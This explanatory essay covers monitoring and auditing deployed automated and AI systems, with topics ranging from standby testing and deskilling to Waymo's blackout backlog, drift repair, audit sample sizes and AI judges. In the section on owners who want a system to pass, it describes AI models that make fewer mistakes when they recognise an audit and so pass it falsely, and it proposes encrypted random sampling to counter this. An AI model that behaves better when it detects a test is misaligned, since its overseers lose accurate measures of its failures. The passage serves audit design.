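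False alarms are just as easy to produce. If the noise variance quadruples while a stays at 0.5, the variance of x rises about as much as it would if a went from 0.5 to 0.9. Checking the autocorrelation too would separate the two cases, but that check can also give false alarms. For example, a software update that smooths a sensor's readings makes neighbouring readings more alike even though the patient hasn't changed.

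Past collapses can make the signs look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) examines simulated systems that collapsed by chance. Just before such a collapse, the system happens to move far from its normal level, which raises the variance and autocorrelation of the latest records. A researcher who studies only collapsed systems may therefore find "warnings" even in systems that had not weakened. The review *Early warning signals* (2013) recommends first working out whether a given kind of system should slow down before it changes, and then choosing a statistical test.

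Engineers can often measure a machine's recovery directly. For example, they can warm a room by two degrees and time how long the controller takes to bring the temperature halfway back. If it used to take ten minutes and now takes an hour, they have good reason to inspect the equipment. An unchanged time is weaker evidence that the equipment is sound, because the test covers only disturbances of about that size.

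### How often to test a standby

A backup generator sits idle most of the time, so a fault in it causes no symptoms until somebody needs the power. The chance that it is broken at that moment depends on how often people test it.

Suppose a standby fails at a constant rate of λ per year, and that people test it every T years and repair any fault at once. At time t after a test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Averaging this over the interval between tests gives

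average unavailability ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The 2 appears because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests and stays hidden until the next one. With 0.1 failures a year and yearly tests, a standby is unavailable 5% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or 0.4%. After ten years without a test, the chance that the standby no longer works is about 63%.

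Testing too often can also reduce availability, because many standbys can't do their job during a test. If each test takes eight hours, monthly tests make the standby unavailable for another 1.1% of the year, which is more than hidden failures do. Total unavailable time is lowest with a test about every seven weeks.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test starts the generator without connecting it to the hospital's equipment, and one fault in five appears only under load. These faults occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, and the test misses them. Over ten years, they make the generator unavailable about 9% of the time on average, however often staff run the test.

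### Doctors who lose practice

A person who takes over from a machine may also lose skill between the times they are needed. Research on colonoscopy gives some direct evidence of this. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. If the AI is unavailable, the doctor has to find them unaided.

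In a study published in August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well doctors did this before and after four Polish centres introduced the AI. They looked only at procedures without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 19 experienced doctors:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 795 | 648 |
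| Procedures that found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned doctors or centres to AI at random, so a change in patients or season could explain it. The procedures took place between September 2021 and March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*), and the later months fell in a pandemic winter, when a different mix of patients may have come in. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk speculated that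 doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Other research suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, says evidence on the question is scarce. A stronger test would introduce the AI at centres in random order and keep measuring unassisted detection at all of them.

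A hospital can check its own fallback without knowing the cause, by switching the AI off for a random sample of procedures and tracking the detection rate. But detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes roughly 820 unassisted procedures in each period. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 unassisted procedures each before and 34 after, so chance alone would typically move one doctor's result by 10 points. To check individual doctors, a hospital could show them recorded examinations with known adenomas, although people may concentrate harder in a test.

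### When every car asks for help at once

A fallback that works for one machine can fail when hundreds need it at the same time. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

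Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 PM. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though it says some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

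Workers had to retrieve the rest by hand. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the number at 63 or more. It also reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but with only 829 cars in the area, that figure must refer to stops.)

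Waymo's hotline for emergency workers also became overloaded. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 PM because its own depots had lost power.

An example with invented numbers shows how a team can fall behind. Suppose a company has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour. Normally each car asks for help once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour, and staff answer almost immediately. During a power cut, each moving car asks twice an hour. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows until only 300 cars are moving, because they send 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 500 cars are stopped, and the average wait is 500/600 of an hour, or 50 minutes.

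Testing one car at a time would never reveal this, because staff would answer each test request promptly. The standby formula doesn't cover it either, since the remote staff were available but too few for the number of requests. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages. An auditor would need to test the remote team with a realistic surge, or at least compare the number of requests it can handle with the number the whole fleet could send. At a city hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has.

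Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". But the cars' design contributed, because it made them all depend on the same staff. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might therefore have had to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

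Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks during an unusual event. Waymo therefore needs evidence that the cars handle dark junctions well enough on their own.

### Putting a system back into service

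After a fallback takes over, someone has to decide when the automated system is fit to return. Retraining a model on recent data to repair it doesn't establish that the new model works.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested several repairs on a model that sorts short requests to a voice assistant. For each request, the model chooses one of five intentions and gives a confidence. The software acts on its own if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a person decides. The operator promises that at least 95% of the decisions the software makes alone are right.

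Each test stream had 9,000 requests, with a change somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. In some streams, requests on new topics appeared. In others, two pairs of intentions swapped labels (a form of concept drift), or the language changed from Portuguese to English. Without repair, accuracy among the accepted decisions fell by 6.0 points after the new topics and 9.5 points after the swapped labels, but did not fall after the change of language. People supplied the true answer for every request the software passed to them and for a random 5% of those it handled alone.

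Brom divided each stream into windows of 500 requests. The table gives the share of windows after the change in which the software broke its promise:

| Repair | New topics | Swapped labels | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% | 3% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 26% |
| Retrain when there is strong evidence of harm | 86% | 93% | 0% |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each level of confidence | 57% | 38% | 0% |
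| Choose the threshold again in every window | 37% | 21% | 0% |

Regular retraining helped a little with new topics and more with swapped labels, but it made things worse when the change was harmless. Brom's method, which retrains only on strong evidence of harm, avoided that damage but reacted too slowly to real harm. It checked only about 25 of the software's own decisions per window, and typically first retrained 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 after labels were swapped. Brom set a success criterion in advance and reports that the method did not meet it.

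Choosing the threshold again worked best in this table. It makes the software hand more cases to people when the model gets worse, but it doesn't improve the model. After the labels were swapped, people had to supply 572 answers per 1,000 requests, compared with 133 under Brom's method. An organisation without enough reviewers would soon have a queue like Waymo's.

In a further experiment, Brom re-estimated accuracy at each level of confidence but gave old results less weight. The software still failed to meet its guarantee in 26% of windows for new topics and 22% for swapped labels, but these shares were lower than before, so the method may be as good a repair as moving the threshold.

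Brom also tried to fix the way his method chose a new threshold after retraining, and the best fix depended on the kind of drift:

- Choosing the threshold on examples that the retraining had not used lowered the share of broken promises by 9.2 points for new topics, but did not help with swapped labels. A model usually does better on examples it has just learned from, so they make it look more accurate than it is.
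- A stricter search lowered the share by 21.7 points for swapped labels but made no detectable difference for new topics. It starts at the highest threshold and stops at the first one that fails, whereas the original search accepted the lowest threshold that passed, even if higher ones had failed.
- Giving extra weight to the randomly checked decisions lowered the share by 17.9 points for swapped labels, again with no detectable effect for new topics. Without the weights, most of the examples were hard cases that the software had passed to people.

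Combining all three kept the gain for new topics but lost nearly all of it for swapped labels. Brom suggests too few examples were left for any threshold to pass, but does not test this.

These results come from a preprint by a single author, Brom, who chose many of the comparisons after seeing data. On real news headlines, his method had the lowest cost in nine of ten year-to-year changes. In the tenth, which hurt the model most, choosing the threshold again in every window had the lowest cost.

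An operator can also require a repaired model to pass a minimum test before it returns to use. If the model's true accuracy is 95% or lower, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A run of 59 random cases without a mistake is therefore enough to claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that accuracy is above 95%. If the operator allows one mistake, the same claim requires 93 cases. Claiming accuracy above 99% requires 299 cases without a mistake. The cases have to come from current use, since old ones may not include whatever caused the fault.

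### Keeping the evidence that still holds

Repeating every test after every change takes a lot of work, but keeping all the old results is unsafe. In *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change*, Li and Chen (2026) propose recording which assumptions each result depends on. When an assumption fails, the operator withdraws only the results that relied on it.

One of their examples uses simulated records of how much longer 100 engines will last. The old reports capped every value at 200 and divided it by 200. The new ones cap it at 125 and divide by 125. An old score x therefore converts to a new score y:

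y = min(1, 1.6x)

An engine with 100 units of life left scores 0.5 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new one. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the average new score is at most 0.5. The operator converts 32 old scores and inspects the other 68 engines directly. The average is 0.5956, which is above 0.5.

Suppose someone finds a reason to doubt the conversion. Only the 68 direct scores still count. Each of the 32 converted scores could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the average could be between about 0.409 and 0.729, and the question is open again. Inspecting those 32 engines settles it, while a full reset would mean inspecting all 100.

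The operator has to store the source of each score as well as the result. If all 100 scores had come from conversion, the average would also have been 0.5956, but losing the conversion would have left no evidence.

In separate tests on four datasets, Li and Chen compared this selective withdrawal with a full reset:

| Records | Inspections after selective withdrawal | Inspections after a full reset |
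|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 202 | 303 |
| Engines | 66 | 100 |
| Wheat seeds | 140 | 210 |
| Air quality | 5,116 | 7,674 |

The saving is about a third each time, but this depends on how much independent evidence the researchers included. In practice the saving could be much larger or smaller.

Reusing old evidence can require more inspections than starting again. In a test on census records, the operator had replaced a model and kept only a summary of the old results. One method of building on that summary took a median of 10,112 new inspections, while starting again took 3,584 and answered slightly more of the questions.

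The method also relies on an accurate list of assumptions. If nobody recorded that a result depended on a particular sensor, the result will still count as valid after that sensor fails.

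## Combining the checks into an audit

An auditor needs several checks because each one detects only some faults. In the table below, "yes" means the fault changes the check's result, although a small sample may miss it.

| Fault | Reference measurement | Input test | Labelled sample | Action test | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads a constant amount too low | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
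| The system has a new kind of user | No | If the inputs record the difference | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The cue stops predicting the outcome, but the inputs look the same | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The action gets weaker | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| The fallback is missing or overloaded | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A biased sensor shifts the inputs, but an input test won't detect this if a controller has already brought the readings back to their target. A labelled sample helps only if the outcome comes from a different instrument, since otherwise the bias is in the label too. An action test compares readings before and after an action, so a constant bias b cancels:

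(x₂ + b) − (x₁ + b) = x₂ − x₁

A scale error doesn't cancel. If a sensor reads 10% too high, the action looks 10% stronger than it is.

When an action weakens, a controller issues larger commands, so an input test responds if the system's own commands are among the inputs. A labelled sample may show worse outcomes, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the prediction or the action is at fault. A recovery test may show a slower return to normal.

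### Diagnosing a fall in glucose readings

Suppose a clinic has 400 patients who wear glucose sensors and inject their own insulin. Over a month, their average reading falls from 170 to 155 mg/dL. The sensors may have begun to read too low, the patients may have changed, or the treatment may have improved. The drop will not set off a high-glucose alarm, because it looks like an improvement.

The clinic starts with the sensors, because it needs their readings to investigate the other explanations. It asks 50 randomly chosen patients to take a fingerstick reading while their glucose is steady. The sensors read 6 mg/dL lower than the meters on average, but the same comparison a month earlier found no difference. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 11 mg/dL, the average of 50 has a standard error of about 1.6, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The sensors account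 for about 6 of the 15 points.

Next, the clinic looks at its patients. Pregnant women, who aim for lower glucose, have gone from 5% of the patients to 15%. Before the fall, their readings averaged 132 and everyone else's averaged 172. With those averages unchanged, the new mix alone would change the overall average from

0.95 × 172 + 0.05 × 132 = 170

to

0.85 × 172 + 0.15 × 132 = 166

which accounts for another 4 points.

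At the start of the month, the clinic had also given a new dosing app to half its patients, chosen at random. Their readings now average 10 mg/dL lower than the other half's. The sensors' bias is the same in both halves, so it doesn't affect this comparison. Because only half the patients have the app, it lowers the overall average by 5 mg/dL, which accounts for the rest of the fall.

Real figures would rarely add up so exactly. If patients' averages vary with a standard deviation of 30, the app could plausibly account for anything from 2 to 8 points of the fall. But if the clinic had given everyone the app at once, it would have had no comparison group and could only have credited the app with whatever the sensors and the patient mix didn't explain, including any effect of the season.

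The clinic should replace the sensors and keep the app. If it had attributed the whole fall to the app, it would have overestimated the app's benefit threefold and left its patients with faulty sensors.

### What each check must specify

A check is useful only if somebody acts on the result in time. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, developers should specify five things for each condition they monitor: the assumption, the signal and how often to measure it, the rule for deciding that the assumption has failed, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to decide. Here are two checks for an insulin pump, with invented values:

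| | Sensor check | Fallback check |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The sensor's error stays below 30 mg/dL | The manual schedule still suits the patient |
| Signal | A meter reading every three days, while glucose is steady | The average daily insulin dose, once a month |
| Decision rule | The two readings differ by more than 35 mg/dL, which allows 5 for the meter's own error | The schedule differs from the average dose by more than 20% |
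| Response and deadline | Stop automatic dosing at once and replace the sensor within four hours | Revise the schedule within a week |
| Who decides | The patient | The diabetes nurse |

The deadline depends on how quickly the fault does harm. In the worst case, a fault begins just after a check, so the check protects people only if

time between checks + time to get the result + time to respond < time until serious harm

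A blocked tube can lead to ketoacidosis within hours, so a check every three days can't protect against it, however accurate the check. That fault needs an automatic alarm. A manual schedule usually goes out of date over months, so a monthly check is frequent enough.

Some organisations haven't decided how to respond to an anomaly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

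The specification also has to define what the system does when a check is missed. For example, if a patient runs out of test strips, the pump could treat the sensor as unreliable after four days without a comparison.

### How many cases to examine

Suppose an auditor examines n randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

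upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If each case takes ten minutes to review, the costs are:

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

After a clean audit of 300 cases, a system that handles 10,000 cases a day could therefore still be making nearly 100 failures a day. The 1.0% limit holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

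Insisting on no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. The auditor can allow some failures by using a larger sample or a looser limit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) sets the limit at 5% and passes a system with at most 11 failures in 400 cases. Under this rule, a system that fails 5% of the time has less than a 2.5% chance of passing, while one that fails 2% of the time has about an 89% chance.

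The paper tests audits like this one in five simulations. Because all the systems are invented, the results show how large a problem is under the stated assumptions, but not how common it is.

One simulation concerns systems that their owners withdraw, change and submit again, up to 24 times. Each new version had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its failure rate was exactly 5%, the lowest rate that should not pass. The simulation compared three ways of setting the allowed risk of a false pass:

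| Rule | Acceptable versions that passed | Runs with at least one false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk each time | 94% | 23% |
| Half the previous risk each time | 21% | 1% |
| A budget that grows with each pass and shrinks with each rejection | 92% | 34% |

Halving the risk prevented nearly all false passes, but it soon made the test so strict that almost nothing could pass. The growing budget instead controls roughly the share of passes that are false, and it kept that share to about 3%. When the bad versions failed 8% of the time, hardly any passed under any of the rules. So I would avoid the halving rule for a system that changes often, because it rejects many good versions to keep out ones that are barely over the limit.

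### When an overall pass hides a failing group

Suppose 1% of a system's users belong to a group for whom it fails 15% of the time, three times the limit, while it fails 2% of the time for everyone else. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% = 2.13%

In deVadoss's calculations, this system passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. With 1,600 cases it passes almost every time, because a larger sample measures the overall rate more precisely and that rate is below 5%.

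The 400 cases include only about four from the group. Even if the group's failure rate is 15%, there is a 52% chance that none of the four fails. At the confidence level used here, an auditor needs at least 72 cases without a failure to show that a group's rate is below 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing a group whose true rate is 2%, the auditor needs 312 cases from it. If the auditor samples all users at random, getting those 312 takes about 31,200 cases.

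An auditor who can identify the group in advance can select 312 of its members directly, which cuts the number of cases to review by a factor of a hundred. A small hospital may still wait a long time for 312 such patients. The auditor should also choose the groups before seeing any results, since among many groups that the system handles well, at least one will probably look bad by chance.

### When falling back costs more than it saves

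An audit may lead the operator to withdraw the system and switch to a fallback, which has its own drawbacks. deVadoss simulated 2,000 runs of 2,000 cases each. The system failed in 2% of the first 1,000 cases, and then its failure rate rose. A monitor watched the failures and, after an alarm, switched to a fallback that failed 1% of the time.

| | Rise to 20% | Rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the monitor raised an alarm | 100% | 45% |
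| Average delay, where there was an alarm | 55 cases | 490 cases |
| Average failures without the monitor | 219.9 | 100.2 |
| Average failures with the monitor | 40.6 | 84.1 |

The monitor prevented most of the failures when the rate jumped to 20%. A rate of 8% is much closer to the 5% limit, so the evidence built up slowly, and more than half the runs reached 1,000 cases without an alarm.

Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the extra cost f of handling one case by the fallback, measured as a fraction of the cost of one failure. Let p be the system's failure rate and q the fallback's. Each case sent to the fallback avoids p − q failures on average, so falling back saves money only if

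f < p − q

Suppose a failure costs £100. If the system fails 20% of the time, human review avoids £19 of failure costs per case, so it is worthwhile at £15 but not at £20. If the system fails 8% of the time, review avoids only £7 per case and is not worthwhile at either price. The simulation gave the same break-even points.

Withdrawal reduced failures in every version of the simulation, even where the total cost rose, so an organisation that counts only failures will always favour it. The stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco are a real example of the harm a fallback can do, since they delayed emergency services without crashing into anything. An auditor should record how many cases go to the fallback and what happens to them.

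The formula requires a cost for each failure, and the simulation used the same cost for all of them. If a failure can kill someone, almost any affordable fallback is worth using.

### When somebody wants the system to pass

The company that runs a system often has a strong interest in the audit's result. It may also tell the auditor what the system is used for, which determines the cases in the audit. deVadoss simulated 500 systems, each with eight kinds of task. In 421 of them, the true failure rate was above the 5% limit. These systems passed 0.2% of the time when their owners described the mix of tasks honestly, but they passed 46% of the time when the owners exaggerated the share of easy tasks.

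A regulator can compare the description with the tasks the system later receives, and fine the owner according to the difference. With a large enough fine, the rate of false passes fell back to 0.2%. But the regulator needs records of real use, such as logs held by a cloud provider.

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a system fails 6% of the time, but makes 60% fewer mistakes on cases it recognises as part of an audit. If it recognises every case, its measured failure rate drops to 2.4%. In the simulation, such a system passed 74% of audits, compared with 9% when it recognised only half the cases.

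The proposed remedy is to audit cases from real use. Before the system starts work, the auditor picks future cases at random and publishes an encrypted list of them. After the system has handled them, the auditor reveals the list and has the outcomes judged. Encryption hides the list from the system, and publishing it in advance prevents the auditor from swapping cases after seeing the results. In the simulation, this reduced false passes to 0.2%. The method works only where an independent person can establish afterwards whether each case went well.

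### How often to audit

Frequent audits cost more, while rare ones let faults last longer. Suppose an audit costs c, new faults begin at a rate of λ per day, and an undetected fault costs h per day. With an audit every T days, a fault lasts T/2 days on average before somebody finds it, so

average cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

The total is lowest when

T = √(2c/(λh))

If an audit costs £600, a fault begins about once every 300 days, and an undetected fault costs £500 a day, the best interval between audits is about 27 days. If an undetected fault cost four times as much per day, the interval should be half as long.

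The formula assumes that the audit finds every fault and that a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, but many faults follow a change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that should prompt a review, including retraining, software updates, a new or recalibrated sensor, new tasks or users, and an incident. Several of Anthropic's problems in 2025 appeared or got worse after engineers changed a setting or rewrote code, so a check right after each change could have found them sooner than a monthly one.

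When time is limited, it seems sensible to re-audit whatever has changed most often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this on the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents find and use outside tools. The registry lists the servers that provide these tools and describes each in up to 100 characters. A security scanner may read the description to judge whether a server looks safe, and that verdict may no longer apply if the description changes.

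Bharti compared 120 copies of the registry made from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in that time. About 75% of entries never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. This seems like a good reason to concentrate on the most active entries.

To test the idea, Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, re-audited the top 5%, and counted how many later changes this would have caught. Ranking by description changes caught only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% when new servers were included.

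Past changes helped predict new ones. Servers whose descriptions had changed in the first half of the study had a 13.8% chance of a change in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only 5% of servers had any earlier change, so the ranking had no information about the rest. About half the changes were on servers that had joined after the ranking and had no history.

Bharti recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each description and re-checking a server as soon as the fingerprint changes, which means about 39 checks a day. A regular sweep of the whole registry covers new servers and anything else that was missed. A weekly sweep takes about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630.

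A fingerprint detects only changes in the text it covers, so it misses a server that starts to behave differently while its description stays the same. The study didn't observe the servers' behaviour and covers only one registry. Bharti corrected several figures after the first version.

The daily rate of change can mislead people choosing an interval. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed in some way. If a different set of servers changed each day, about 36% would have changed after 30 days. The measured figure was 12%, because the same servers kept changing.

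Bharti also examined the verdicts of a scanner he runs. About 4% of them, or 747, applied to a description that was no longer published. In 379 of these, the description was already out of date when the scanner checked it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. More frequent audits wouldn't fix that, since each would read the same old copy.

### Auditing the auditor

People increasingly use one AI model to grade another's work because they can't read everything themselves. In some hospitals, an AI scribe drafts a note of each consultation, and an AI judge can score it against a list of criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions, the note can pass.

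A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still make this kind of error. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the clinicians on 95% of notes but misses every unsafe one. A judge's verdicts can also depend heavily on its instructions. In one audit of commercial scribes that the paper cites, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

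Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians review a random sample of cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and that the hospital use a CUSUM to track how often the two disagree. Suppose clinicians review 50 notes a week and normally disagree with the judge on five. If the CUSUM subtracts 7.5 from each week's count and has a threshold of 10, it raises the alarm about four or five weeks after disagreements rise to ten a week.

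The alarm doesn't identify the cause. The company that supplies the judge may have updated it, the scribe may have changed, or the hospital may be seeing different patients. To tell these causes apart, the hospital can keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled and have the judge score them again. If the scores have changed, the judge has changed. If they haven't, the hospital could run the previous version of the scribe on recent consultations to see whether the new version is responsible. The judge may also be unchanged but unreliable on new kinds of patients, which only fresh cases can reveal.

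Disagreement can also stay low while both sides miss the same error, so another clinician should review some of the cases where they agree. Clinicians are also an imperfect reference. In another study the paper cites, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered.

Abou Mrad and colleagues have not tested the proposal. They also warn that switching off a suspect judge may remove a safeguard if that judge blocks unsafe notes or sends urgent cases to a doctor. The judge therefore needs a fallback too.

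### What organisations do now

For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and many had trouble with the basic steps of an audit: finding reliable correct answers to compare results with, setting a baseline, and detecting drift. They also cited cost and a shortage of trained staff. The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is. It lists how often to monitor among the open questions.

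In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources. They found that model performance and drift received much more attention than the responsible use of models, and that researchers often overlooked the difficulties of the people who run the systems.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) later reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and examined how well the methods had been tested. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and nine reported tests in live use. Many of the 45 were companies' product pages, so the companies may have tested some of these tools without publishing the results.

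None of the 94 sources covered a whole system, from incoming data to the effect on users. Only two monitored concept drift directly, although others tracked prediction accuracy, which can reveal some of it. Software usually detects problems and sends alerts, while people still do most of the work of finding the cause. The most frequently reported difficulty was tracing a fault to the right part of the system (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30).

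Alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because they get too many alerts, is another recurring problem, and adding checks can easily make it worse. If an organisation runs five checks every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect 13 false alarms a year. If a real fault occurs once a year, about 13 of every 14 alarms will be false.

The organisation can ask for a second, independent sample before it calls anyone. Two false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.25%, so the yearly total of false alarms falls below one. But if each sample detects a real fault 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The wait for a second sample may also be too long if the fault does harm quickly.

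One fault can set off several checks at once, and Naveed and colleagues describe grouping such alerts as an unsolved problem. A table of faults and checks can help staff group them. If the reference measurement and the input test raise alarms on the same day, a biased sensor could explain both, and one person can investigate them together.

Asking users for reports has similar limits. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

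### What regulators require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. The provider must write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

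The Act leaves much of the audit's design open. deVadoss points out that it doesn't state how confident a provider must be that a system works, or how long that conclusion remains valid. A company could therefore have a monitoring plan and still examine too few cases to detect a serious fault.

US FDA guidance lets makers of medical AI plan certain updates in advance. It calls for a justified reference standard and for test data kept separate from development, but according to Abou Mrad and colleagues, it sets no minimum performance for AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how regulators should evaluate an AI system that supervises another.

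deVadoss proposes that approval should expire on a set date, and earlier if the system changes or a monitor raises an alarm. The operator would then have to switch to the fallback until the system passed a new audit. Aviation has a similar rule, under which a standard airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the aircraft receives the required maintenance.
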